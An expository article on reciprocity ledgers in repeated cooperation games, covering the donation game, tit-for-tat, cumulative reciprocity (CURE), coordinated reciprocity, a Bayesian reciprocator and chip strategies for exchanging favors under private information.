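# Reciprocity ledgers: how counting favors can limit selfishness and exploitation

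## Favors, debts and two risks for a cooperative agent

A reciprocity ledger is a running record of favors given and received. An agent, such as a person, animal, company or computer program, uses it to decide whether to help. A favor is an act that helps the receiver more than it burdens the giver, such as an hour's help with a neighbor's hay before rain. Two agents who trade favors over a long period therefore both end up better off than two who keep to themselves. But each would do even better by accepting favors and giving none, so a cooperative agent runs two risks. Others may take its favors without returning them, and it may gradually start doing the same to anyone willing to give. A ledger is meant to limit both risks while leaving the agent free to cooperate.

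Several disciplines study versions of this idea. Biologists have used reciprocity to explain why unrelated animals help each other, but Carter (2014) reports in *The reciprocity controversy* that most reviews now find it absent or very rare outside humans. Economists study it in repeated games and in mutual credit, where members pay by going into debt to the whole group. Anthropologists have long asked when people count what they give, and Marshall Sahlins classified exchanges partly by how soon and how exactly the giver expects a return. Computer scientists have built balances of favors into networks where machines are not assumed to be trustworthy, and into the rewards used to train learning programs.

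### The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma

In the donation game, two neighbors, Ana and Ben, can each do the other a favor. A favor lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*, with *b* > *c* > 0. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. If Ben helps, Ana gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If Ben refuses, she gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Ana is better off by 1 if she refuses, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. Two agents who each consider only their own payoff will therefore both refuse and get 0, although each would get *b* − *c* = 2 if both helped.

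It is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the best-known version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Any payoffs in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma. Most models also require that two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a victim (here 6 against 5), so that the pair cannot gain by taking turns exploiting each other. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, point out that the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are special only because an influential early study by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used them.

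With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates gives up 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. In the donation game, a player who cooperates always gives up *c* and the other player always gains *b*, so a record can simply count favors.

### What repetition changes

Suppose Ana and Ben expect to meet again and know which meeting will be the last. In theory, neither has a reason to help in the final round, so neither has anything to lose by refusing in the round before it, and the same is true of every earlier round. People do not fully follow this reasoning. In the experiments that Rossetti and Hilbe review, players of longer games tend to cooperate until three or four rounds before the known end. Even participants who had played ten-round games for 20 days still cooperated at high rates until round eight.

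The argument starts from the last round, so it fails when no last round is known. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose that Ben helps until Ana first refuses, then never helps again. Ana can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) if she always helps, but if she refuses now she gets *b* once and then nothing. Helping is at least as good when δ ≥ *c*/*b*, which for these two neighbors means at least a one-in-three chance of meeting again. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives one in two. Rossetti and Hilbe find that cooperation in laboratory experiments rises with the chance of another round and with the reward for cooperating, which is the direction this calculation predicts.

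In this mechanism, called direct reciprocity, an agent helps a partner because that partner can return the help later. The inequality establishes only that cooperation can last. Under the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play, including constant refusal, can also be an equilibrium if the future matters enough. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members copy successful strategies and occasionally try random ones. In populations of 1,000 with frequent experimentation, players reached the highest available payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas tested. In populations of 100 with rare experimentation, payoffs stayed low in many of the donation games. When cooperation broke down, it was typically because reciprocators had drifted toward helping regardless of what they got back, which let defectors exploit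 them.

### Tit-for-tat and old debts

Tit-for-tat, the most famous rule for repeated play, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the two computer tournaments Axelrod organized around 1980, and it won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of the 63 entries and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. But the field favored it, because many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and had written programs that cooperated well with it. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

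Tit-for-tat handles errors poorly. If both neighbors use it and Ben once fails to help by accident, Ana refuses in the next round while Ben, copying her last move, helps. Then Ben refuses and Ana helps, and they keep alternating until another accident occurs. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, each now averages 1 per round instead of 2.

Otto Borufsen's entry held up better, winning about 31% of the reruns and finishing tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat, once there was noise. It plays much like tit-for-tat but also checks the partner's overall rate of cooperation every 25 turns. It also has rules for escaping runs of retaliation, so the longer record cannot be the only reason it did well.

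A rule based on the last move, such as tit-for-tat, also loses track of debts when players make mistakes or have uneven chances to help. If both players move in every round and nobody errs, Ana answers each of Ben's refusals with exactly one of her own, so she is never more than one favor behind. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) accordingly lists equal long-run payoffs among the properties of tit-for-tat.

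The first risk is that slips can make an agent give more than it gets. Suppose Ben means never to help, Ana plays tit-for-tat, and each does the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time. Ben helps by accident in 1% of rounds. Ana has accidents about as often and also deliberately returns Ben's accidental favors, so she helps in just under 2% of rounds, or about two favors for every one she gets. An agent with a running count would have counted Ben's accidental favor against what he already owed. Cumulative reciprocity works this way. An agent using it cooperates unless its partner has defected more often than it has by over a set margin. Li and colleagues proved that such an agent ends up helping a partner like Ben no more often than slips alone would produce.

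Uneven chances to help do more damage. Say Ben helps Ana in January, and between February and June he needs help ten times while she needs none. Ana helps every time, because Ben's last act toward her was a favor, so she has now given ten favors for one. In July Ben refuses to help her, and she then refuses him. In August he helps her once, which puts them back on good terms under the last-move rule, because the rule doesn't count the eight favors he still owes her. Even strict turn-taking, a much milder departure from simultaneous moves, requires different strategies to keep cooperation going under noise (Park et al., 2022, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*).

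### The ledger and its terms

An agent that keeps a ledger decides whether to help based on a running total of favors rather than the last move. Its balance is the number of favors it has given minus the number it has received, so a positive balance means others owe it favors and a negative balance means it owes them. In June, Ana's balance with Ben was +9, so Ben's with Ana was −9. The limit is the largest imbalance an agent or scheme allows before help stops.

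Exploitability and selfishness measure the two risks. Exploitability is the largest net loss that others can impose on an agent, compared with never helping. Selfishness, as used here, is the largest net gain an agent takes from partners willing to help it, counting only favors it has not returned. An agent defaults when it leaves, or refuses to help, while still owing favors.

If every favor costs the giver *c* and benefits the receiver by *b*, the limit determines how much an agent can be exploited. An agent that has given *g* favors and received *r* has lost *cg* − *br*, which equals *c* times its balance (*g* − *r*) minus (*b* − *c*)*r*. A limit of *L* caps the balance at *L*, so the loss cannot exceed *cL*, and each returned favor reduces it. The worst partner is one who accepts *L* favors and returns none.

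The payoffs below compare such a ledger with the two simplest alternatives. They are Ana's payoffs over 100 rounds, and each neighbor can help the other once per round.

| Ana's rule | Ben never helps | Ben always helps | Ben keeps a ledger with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | −100 | 200 | 200 |
| Never help | 0 | 300 | 9 |
| Keep a ledger with a limit of 3 | −3 | 200 | 200 |

If Ana always helps, she does well until she meets a partner who only takes. Her loss then grows with every round, so her exploitability has no bound. If she never helps, she can't be exploited, but she misses nearly all the benefits of cooperation. A ledger-keeping Ben does her three free favors, worth 9, and then stops. Never helping is worthwhile only with a partner who helps unconditionally, and then her selfishness has no bound. If she keeps a ledger, she risks 3, gets the full 200 with either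 cooperative partner, and returns every favor she takes.

The protection is uneven, however. Ana has a strong reason to enforce a limit on what Ben owes her, but a limit on what she owes him restrains her only if he enforces it, or if she has adopted it herself and repays him even when he would have kept giving.

Short memories can also protect a player when both sides move in every round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) reports a complete search of the rules that use the last three rounds. About seven trillion of them, or roughly one in 2.6 million, sustain cooperation and prevent a constant defector from exploiting the player. A ledger gets a similar guarantee from a single number. Having so little to remember may suit people. In studies that Rossetti and Hilbe review, people who only looked at pictures of partners and their moves remembered the moves very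 badly, whereas people who had played against their partners could still tell cooperators from defectors a week later. Rossetti and Hilbe also note that there is little theory on what record an agent should keep of its dealings and how it should respond to that record.

### Four choices in designing a ledger

Raising the limit on the imbalance allows more worthwhile favors, but each step up also raises the amount a cheat can take by *c*. In the table, both neighbors could help in every round, so favors between honest partners stayed balanced. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides which neighbor needs help each time. After 100 occasions, the difference between how many favors Ana and Ben have needed has a standard deviation of ten. A limit of 3 would have stopped help between two honest neighbors long before then.

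The second choice is what to record. Ana can count the favors she receives, but when none arrives she may not know whether Ben refused, had no chance to help, or tried and failed. A running record can also track something other than a balance of favors. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) proposes a strategy based on how consistently the two players' actions have matched over their whole history. This tally recovers after a mistake as their actions match again.

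The ledger also needs a way to value favors. If Ana spends a day on Ben's harvest and Ben lends her a ladder for an afternoon in return, they are even by a simple count. If Ben did this every year, Ana's losses could exceed the ceiling of *cL*, which assumes that all favors cost the same. Counting hours, costs or benefits to the receiver would each give a different balance, and each neighbor has reason to argue for the measure that favors them.

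The last question is whether claims can be transferred to third parties. Suppose Ben owes Ana a favor, Cleo owes Ben one, and Ana needs something that only Cleo can do. If Ben can transfer his claim on Cleo to Ana, Cleo can settle both debts by helping Ana. But Ana then depends on Cleo, whom she has never dealt with, to honor the debt.

This differs from indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps someone and is repaid by others who know of its conduct. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, describes the standard model. Every agent has a public image score that rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, and others help only agents with a positive score. The score tracks what an agent has given and withheld but not what it has received, so it doesn't show what the agent owes. But it can work between agents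 who never meet again, whereas tit-for-tat and private ledgers rely on repeated meetings, which Phelps notes become less likely as a group grows. A private limit also applies to each partner separately, so an agent that allows each newcomer three unreturned favors can lose three to every newcomer.

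## Capping the imbalance between two agents

Under cumulative reciprocity (CURE), before each round with Ben, Ana subtracts the number of times she has defected from the number of times he has. She cooperates if the result, *d*, is at most her tolerance, *D*, and defects if *d* is higher. *D* is zero or a positive whole number. Since *d* starts at 0, she always begins by cooperating.

The table follows a CURE agent with *D* = 2 through seven rounds with an unreliable partner.

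| Round | *d* before | Ana | Ben | *d* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | helps | refuses | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | helps | helps | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | helps | refuses | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | helps | refuses | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | refuses | refuses | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | refuses | helps | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | helps | helps | 2 |

Both neighbors move in every round, so every defection is one favor not given, and *d* is Ana's balance with Ben, the favors she has given him minus the favors she has received from him. She stops helping when *d* reaches *D* + 1, so a tolerance of 2 is the same as a limit of 3.

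Counting defections and counting favors give different results when one agent has more chances to help than the other. In the earlier example, Ben owed Ana nine favors by June, but neither had refused the other, so *d* would have been 0. A ledger for that situation has to track favors, for instance with a chip that passes to whoever helps.

### Why the count stays between 0 and *D* + 1

If nobody makes mistakes, the rule keeps *d* between 0 and *D* + 1. The count starts at 0. While *d* is at most *D*, Ana helps, so *d* stays the same if Ben helps and rises by one if he refuses. When *d* is *D* + 1, she refuses, so *d* stays the same if he refuses and falls to *D* if he helps.

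The upper bound limits how much Ana can be exploited. In the donation game, she can never lose more than *c*(*D* + 1) compared with never helping. Her selfishness is limited by the lower bound, since she never receives more favors than she has given, even from a partner who would give forever. Ben doesn't need to enforce this, because the rule gives her no reason to refuse him until he is behind.

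However, the rule never requires Ben to repay the first *D* favors, so the tolerance is closer to a gift than to a loan. In round 7 Ana starts helping again although Ben still owes her two favors. He can stay two behind for as long as they know each other, provided he matches her from then on.

Suppose Ana plays 100 rounds against a partner who always defects, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and *D* = 2. She cooperates three times and gets nothing, then defects 97 times and gets 1 each time, for a total of 97. Her partner gets 5 in each of the first three rounds and 1 in each of the other 97, for a total of 112. Ana would have earned 100 by always defecting, so she lost 3 points by cooperating at first. Her partner finishes 15 points ahead of her, but 188 short of the 300 each would have earned if both had always cooperated.

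Because the cap applies to each partner separately, Ana would lose 30 points to ten such defectors, or to one who came back nine times under a new false identity each time.

### Equal payoffs and the incentive to cooperate

The 15-point gap follows from the payoffs and the limit on *d*. Ana and Ben earn the same amount when they make the same move, and when only one of them cooperates, the other earns 5 points more. Ben's total lead over Ana is therefore always 5*d*, which cannot exceed 5(*D* + 1). A lead of 15 points averages 0.15 per round over 100 rounds and 0.0015 per round over 10,000.

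Li and colleagues proved a more general theorem. In any symmetric game with two players and two actions, a CURE agent and its partner eventually average the same payoff, whatever the partner's strategy, the tolerance or the error rate. That payoff can be low. Against a constant defector, both players average close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

CURE gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. If there are no errors and a strategy averages more than 3 per round against CURE, the CURE agent must also average more than 3, so together they earn more than 6. But two players can earn at most 6 in a round, so no such strategy exists. Two CURE agents get 3 each, so neither can do better by changing its rule, which makes CURE a Nash equilibrium. Li and colleagues show that this remains true after any sequence of earlier moves.

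The argument relies on payoffs averaged over an endless game, where a few free favors make no difference, but they do affect the totals in a game of known length. If Ana's tolerance is 2, a partner does best over 100 rounds by defecting three times, the last time in the final round. He then earns 306 and she earns 291. Over ten rounds, the same strategy earns him 36 instead of 30, while she gets 21. Even with no known end, a partner who values early payoffs slightly more than late ones gains by taking the *D* free favors at once, because Ana never punishes him for them. A high tolerance therefore suits long relationships much better than short ones.

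### What mistakes do to the count

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* explains that errors are hard to handle because a player must forgive accidental defections and punish malicious ones without knowing which is which. Under CURE, Ana allows for a certain number of unreturned favors, whatever the reason.

If two tit-for-tat players sometimes defect by mistake, they keep retaliating against each other, so in the long run they cooperate only half the time, however rare the mistakes are. A CURE agent subtracts its own defections from its partner's and refuses to help only when the difference exceeds its tolerance, *D*. If Ben's mistakes bring Ana's count to *D* + 1, she refuses once, which lowers it to *D*, and then she helps again. Ben's count is −(*D* + 1) when she refuses, so he has no reason to retaliate.

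Let ε be the probability that a player does the opposite of what it intends. Li and colleagues solved for the long-run cooperation rate of two CURE agents with the same tolerance of at least 1:

cooperation rate = 1 − ε × [2 − 3ε + 2*D*(1 − 2ε)] / [1 − 2ε² + 2*D*(1 − 2ε)]

The table gives some values, along with the rate for two players who always mean to cooperate and fail only by accident.

| Error rate | Always intending to cooperate | CURE, *D* = 1 | CURE, *D* = 2 |
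|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 88.3% |

The shortfall is small because a slip causes retaliation only if it pushes the balance past −*D* or *D*. Random slips by the two players move the balance between these limits, and in the long run it spends equal time at each of the 2*D* + 1 values. When errors are rare, about one slip in every 2*D* + 1 therefore causes retaliation, which is one in three with *D* = 1 and one in five with *D* = 2. More tolerance helps, but the first step or two bring most of the benefit.

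Mistakes also weaken the bound. Once Ana has stopped helping a constant defector, her accidental favors raise *d* and his lower it. Both are equally likely, so *d* moves like the running score in a coin-tossing game. With a 1% error rate and *D* = 2, it will average about 14 after 10,000 rounds, while the rule without errors allows at most 3. Under tit-for-tat, which repays even accidental favors, Ana would give about 98 more favors than she received.

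The opposite happens with a partner who always means to help. If Ana refuses by accident, she owes a favor, but she is already helping in every round and cannot give an extra one. Her debt shrinks only when her partner refuses by accident. After the same 10,000 rounds, she owes about nine favors on average. Both imbalances grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, so their effect on the average payoff per round approaches zero, and neither contradicts the equal-payoff theorem. But with errors, there is no absolute cap on what a CURE agent can lose or take.

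These are errors in acting, and both players see the result. Errors in the record would do more damage, because the two ledgers would no longer agree. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a tolerance of 2 and occasionally record a refusal that never happened. After five false entries between them, at least one player always believes the other is too far behind, and they start alternating as tit-for-tat players do. After six, each can believe the other owes three favors, and both refuse. If each player misreads 1% of the other's favors as refusals, five false entries take about 250 rounds to accumulate. Comparing ledgers now and then would fix this if both players report honestly.

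### Where CURE does badly

Unconditional cooperators earn slightly more than CURE agents when their partner uses CURE, because they never retaliate and so avoid the occasional round in which one player refuses and the other helps. With 1% errors and *D* = 1, an unconditional cooperator averages 2.990 per round against a CURE agent, while another CURE agent averages 2.987. The difference is about a tenth of a percent, and Li and colleagues accordingly call CURE an approximate equilibrium when errors are rare. But if agents copy more successful strategies, even this small advantage can let unconditional cooperators spread among CURE agents, and defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

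Win-stay lose-shift causes a bigger problem. A player using it repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. Suppose Ben uses this rule and defects once by accident while Ana helps. He has just earned 5, so he keeps defecting until her tolerance runs out. She then refuses, and he switches to helping. But she still counts him as one favor too far behind and refuses again, so he switches back to defecting just as she resumes cooperating. This three-round cycle repeats until another slip breaks it. In Li and colleagues' calculations, all four combinations of moves occur equally often in the long run, so each player averages 2.25 instead of nearly 3, although both rules cooperate well with copies of themselves.

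CURE is not evolutionarily stable either, meaning that a population of CURE agents can't keep out every possible newcomer. But neither is any other strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Hutter (2023) notes in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, so how a rule does against a realistic mix of rivals is more informative.

### CURE against thousands of rivals

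Li and colleagues first introduced CURE with *D* = 1, as 0.1% of agents, into nine populations that each used a single other strategy. Strategies with higher payoffs became more common in each generation. CURE took over six of the nine populations, including constant defectors, three versions of tit-for-tat and an extortionate strategy designed to gain twice as much as its partner from cooperation. The equal-payoff theorem would suggest the last result, since an extortionist can't earn more than a partner that always ends up with the same payoff.

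CURE could spread in a population using win-stay lose-shift only if CURE agents already made up about 49% of the population, or 37% when errors were more frequent. It also failed to spread in the two populations that were already very cooperative, one of them made up of unconditional cooperators. When defectors were added to the unconditional cooperators, CURE could coexist with both.

For a broader test, the researchers used strategies that depend only on the last round. Each one gives a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. With 11 possible values for each probability, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 such strategies, and all were equally common at the start. Without CURE, the population settled on a mixture of generous versions of tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperate after a defection. When CURE was added, the vast majority of the population adopted it, whether *D*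 was 1 or 2, and average payoffs rose slightly.

Keeping count was most useful when mutual cooperation paid only modestly more than mutual defection. The researchers varied the reward for mutual cooperation, which is normally 3, and kept the other payoffs at 5, 1 and 0. CURE was most common when the reward was below 3.625, generous tit-for-tat between 3.625 and 3.675, and win-stay lose-shift from 3.675 up. That last range includes a reward of 4, which makes the game a donation game where the recipient of a favor gains four times what the giver loses.

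The pattern held in some richer settings. In one game, mutual cooperation raises the value of the next round's favors from 1.01 to 1.5 times their cost. Strategies based on the last round could not sustain cooperation with benefits this small, but cooperation evolved readily once CURE was available. In a public goods game, four players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and is then split equally. A CURE agent in this game ends up with the average payoff of the rest of its group. This is a weaker form of fairness than the two-player theorem gives, because one member can still do well at another's expense.

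### Do people play this way?

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with 172 people in the United Kingdom, who played in pairs online for small sums. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and each round after that had a 50% chance of being the last. In half of the pairs, the computer reversed 10% of decisions. Players knew the error rate and were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate. They cooperated 73.3% of the time without errors and 62.7% of the time with them.

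The researchers then counted how many of each person's 20 decisions matched the predictions of CURE with *D* = 3 and of each of seven other rules, including tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. All eight rules did equally well without errors, but with errors, only CURE correctly predicted all 20 decisions for a substantial number of participants.

Two features of the design may favor CURE. Before every decision, the screen showed how often each player had cooperated so far, which is the information a CURE player needs. People who had to remember the history might rely more on the last round. The comparison also left out unconditional cooperation. With a tolerance of 3 and only 20 rounds, CURE rarely calls for a refusal between two well-meaning players, even when 10% of moves go wrong, so someone who always cooperated without counting would usually have matched CURE perfectly.

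Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed 12 other experiments and found that simpler strategies, which react only to the last round and leave part of the choice to chance, describe behavior adequately. Their best description sorts people into three types, including defectors and cautious cooperators. Rossetti and Hilbe conclude that theory has trouble predicting which strategies people use in games with no fixed end. Li and colleagues suggest that CURE resembles people's rough sense of whether a friendship is fair, though they don't assume that people consciously choose it. An experiment that shows exact totals on the screen can't really test that resemblance.

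### Other ways to summarize a history

An agent could also track something other than a balance. Hutter's *longterm tit-for-tat* counts how often the partner has defected right after the agent cooperated, and compares this count with the number expected from accidents alone. The agent starts with ordinary tit-for-tat. Once it has cooperated at least five times, it cooperates whenever the count is less than two standard deviations above the expected number. With a 1% error rate and 10,000 acts of cooperation, accidents should produce about 100 unprovoked defections, and the agent tolerates up to about 120.

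Under Hutter's rule, a partner can hide deliberate defections among accidental ones, but the number that go unpunished grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A CURE agent's balance drifts at the same rate under errors. An agent using Hutter's rule must know or estimate the error rate, whereas a CURE agent needs only a tolerance.

*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* proposes a strategy called coordinated reciprocity (CORE), in which an agent tracks whether the two players' moves match, not who owes whom. Its tally starts at zero and can rise to a threshold *K*. The agent adds one when the moves match and subtracts one when they differ, except that a mismatch at *K* resets the tally to zero. It cooperates only when the tally is at *K*, so two CORE agents refuse each other *K* times and then cooperate.

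CORE is an equilibrium if *K* is at least *c*/(*b* − *c*). The case of a constant defector shows why. His refusals match the agent's, so the tally climbs to *K*, the agent gives him one favor, and the tally resets to zero. He gets *b* once every *K* + 1 rounds, while a cooperator gets *b* − *c* every round. Defecting is no better than cooperating if *b*/(*K* + 1) is at most *b* − *c*, which rearranges to the condition above. When a favor is worth 1.2 times its cost, *K* must be at least 5.

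Because of this threshold, two CORE agents with *K* = 5 stop cooperating for five rounds after a single mistake. With a 1% error rate, this lowers their cooperation rate to about 90%, compared with almost 99% for two CURE agents. In *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) reduced this loss in a closely related rule. After a long enough run of matching moves, their agent forgives one mismatch and keeps cooperating, but it won't forgive another until its partner has rebuilt the run.

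The rules differ most with partners who never adapt. The table gives the number of favors exchanged over 100 rounds without errors.

| Rule | Favors given to a partner who never helps | Favors given to a partner who always helps | Favors received from that partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Longterm tit-for-tat | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| CURE, *D* = 2 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| CORE, *K* = 5 | 16 | 0 | 100 |

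CORE has no cap on either side. It keeps doing occasional favors for a constant defector, and it never helps a constant helper, because their moves never match and the tally stays at zero. Yet CORE did better than CURE in mixed populations, although CURE did slightly better when they were the only two strategies. When unconditional cooperators were also present, they spread by displacing CURE, and CORE then took over by exploiting them. CORE also outperformed more than 200 strategies from a standard software library when a favor's benefit to the recipient was at least 1.4 times what the giver gave up.

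*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with a judgment about the partner's character. Its agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff fully and weights each partner's payoff by *p*, the probability that the partner has the same values. It therefore helps when *p* times the benefit to the partner is greater than the cost to itself. Because *p* starts at 0.5, the agent would do a stranger a favor worth three times its cost but not one worth only 1.5 times. It then updates *p* after every move using Bayes' rule.

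The agent interprets a refusal in light of what came before. Suppose it thinks a stranger might share its values (50%), be selfish (25%) or be an unconditional altruist (25%), and that moves go wrong 2.5% of the time. One unprovoked refusal lowers *p*, the probability that the stranger shares its values, to less than 5%. The agent will then help only if the partner gains over 20 times what the agent loses. But if the agent refused first, the partner may have been reciprocating, so *p* falls much less. The agent also becomes more forgiving as it grows sure of a partner. By contrast, a CURE agent with *D* = 2 lets a newcomer refuse twice but tolerates no further refusals from an old friend who has used up that allowance.

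In simulated populations of ten, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, it still beat selfish players at error rates approaching 30%, whereas the classic strategies it faced in the repeated prisoner's dilemma broke down above 10%. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues didn't test it against CURE, but it did beat the most similar player they tested, which tries to keep its total payoffs level with its partners'. However, the Bayesian Reciprocator compares partners with a predefined list of types, while CURE's equal-payoff theorem holds for any partner, even one its designers didn't anticipate.

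The Bayesian Reciprocator also has no built-in limit on selfishness. It gradually learns to distinguish an altruist from a partner with its own values, and the more certain it is that it has met an altruist, the less weight it gives to that partner's payoff. Hutter considers this kind of behavior a virtue and argues that a good strategy should always defect against someone who cooperates regardless. Defecting does score higher, since a constant helper is worth 5 points a round to a defector and only 3 to a cooperator. CURE agents give up those 2 extra points because they limit how much they exploit generous partners. But this restraint also lets unconditional helpers multiply and attract defectors, which makes a population of CURE agents easier to invade.

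## Trading favors when the chance to help is private

A CURE agent compares the two players' refusals, but it often can't tell whether the other player has refused. Suppose Ana asks Ben to help her move a piano on Saturday, and he says he has to work. If that is true, he had no chance to help, so he hasn't refused. If he is free, he has defected, but Ana doesn't know which is the case. If she counts every excuse as a refusal, she punishes him even when he really is busy, but if she accepts every excuse, he can take her help for years without returning it.

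Ana and Ben both see the favors that happen. If their ledger counts only those favors, Ana doesn't have to decide which excuses to believe, but the ledger has to give Ben a reason to help when he could safely pretend to be busy.

### Möbius's model and the chip rule

The economist Markus Möbius introduced the standard model of this problem in 2001. Two players meet repeatedly, chances to do a favor come at random, and only the player who gets a chance knows about it. Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, use a version with separate rounds. In each round, Ana receives a dollar with probability *p*, Ben receives one with probability *p*, and otherwise neither does. Whoever gets the dollar must either spend it in that round or give it to the other player, for whom it is worth *g* > 1 dollars. A player who gets no dollar sees only whether a gift arrives,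 and if none does, never learns whether the partner had a dollar to give.

Each player averages *pg* per round, the efficient payoff, if both always give, and *p* if both keep what they get. A favor costs the giver the $1 he or she could have kept.

Under the chip rule, each of the two players starts with *n* imaginary chips. Whenever one player gives the other a dollar, the receiver hands over a chip in return. A player who gets a dollar always gives it away, unless the partner has no chips left. That partner gets no more help until they earn a chip back by doing a favor. The chips exist only between these two players, unlike the tokens that circulate in some larger groups.

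The chips are another way to record a balance. Ana's balance is the number of chips she holds minus *n*, so it can range from −*n* to *n*. If Ben says he had no dollar to give, the balance doesn't change, whether or not he is lying.

A partner who hides every dollar therefore costs Ana at most *n* dollars. The rule does less to limit her own selfishness. Although she gives whenever she can, if her partner ignores the chips and always gives, a run of luck can put her any number of favors in debt unless she also turns down favors when she has no chips.

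Möbius's version is less efficient than this one because cooperation breaks down once a player has issued a certain number of chips. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, notes that Möbius focused on the case of a single chip and showed that it can sustain cooperation even in a network where any two agents rarely meet.

### What the limit costs honest players

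When Ana holds all the chips and receives a dollar, she keeps it, even though Ben would have gained more from it. How much the pair loses this way depends on how often one of them runs out of chips.

In each round, Ana gains a chip with probability *p* and loses one with probability *p*, except that she can't go above 2*n* or below 0. Each step up is exactly as likely as the step back down, so in the long run she spends the same share of rounds, 1/(2*n* + 1), at each of the 2*n* + 1 possible holdings. Ben's dollars reach her unless she has no chips, and she keeps her own only when she has all of them. Her average payoff per round is therefore

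*p*(2*n* × *g* + 1)/(2*n* + 1).

If *g* is 2, this is 5/6 of the efficient payoff when each player starts with one chip, and 21/22 when each starts with five. These fractions overstate how much the rule achieves, because players who never cooperate already get half the efficient payoff when *g* is 2. Full cooperation gains each player *p*(*g* − 1), and the chip rule captures 2*n*/(2*n* + 1) of that gain, which is two-thirds with one chip each and ten-elevenths with five.

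### Why an honest player gives

Ana has just received a dollar. She can keep it without Ben ever knowing, or give it away and get a chip. She has a reason to be honest only if the chip is worth more to her than the dollar.

One way to value a chip is to imagine two copies of Ana who have the same luck from now on, one with *k* chips and the other with *k* − 1. They receive the same payoffs until one of two things happens. If Ben gets a dollar when the poorer copy has no chips, she misses a favor that the richer copy receives in exchange for her last chip, which puts the richer copy ahead by *g*. If Ana gets a dollar when the richer copy holds all the chips, the richer copy keeps it while the poorer copy gives hers away, which puts the richer copy ahead by 1. In both cases the two copies then hold the same number of chips, so their payoffs are the same from then on.

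The extra chip therefore eventually brings in either *g* or 1. The chance that it brings in *g* is (2*n* − *k* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), by the usual formula for a random walk between two barriers. For very patient players, the value of the *k*th chip is therefore

[(2*n* − *k* + 1)*g* + *k*]/(2*n* + 1),

which is the expression that Olszewski and Safronov derive by solving the equations for each holding. It is an average of *g* and 1, so it is always more than the dollar that the favor costs. With *g* = 2 and five chips each, the first chip is worth about $1.91 and the tenth about $1.09.

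Ben is honest for the same reason. He can always claim to be busy without being caught, but each time he does, he passes up a chip worth more than the effort he saves.

Olszewski and Safronov also apply the rule to two firms that collude to keep prices high. The firm that makes a sale owes its rival a chip, and the firm with lower costs usually makes the sale. The exchange is fair between the two firms, but their customers pay higher prices.

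### Why impatient players can use only a few chips

A player who hides a dollar benefits immediately instead of waiting for a chip to pay off. The temptation to hide is strongest for a player who already holds nearly all the chips. With *g* = 2 and five chips each, the tenth chip is worth only nine cents more than the dollar. If each player receives a dollar in one round out of four, that chip takes 20 rounds on average to pay off. Adding more chips reduces the last chip's extra value and lengthens the wait.

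Let δ now be the value a player puts on a dollar in the next round, compared with a dollar in this one. A chance that the relationship ends lowers δ, just as impatience does. Solving the same equations exactly for *g* = 2 and *p* = 1/4 gives the largest number of chips for which neither player ever gains by hiding a dollar.

| δ | Most chips each player can start with | Share of the gain from cooperation captured | Most a player can lose to a partner who never gives |
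|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 67% | $1 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 86% | $3 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 95% | $10 |
| 0.9999 | 32 | 98% | $32 |

If δ is below about 0.93, the players can't sustain even one chip each, but they can share a single chip as long as δ is at least 0.8. One player does a favor and then waits for the other to return it before doing another, which captures half the gain.

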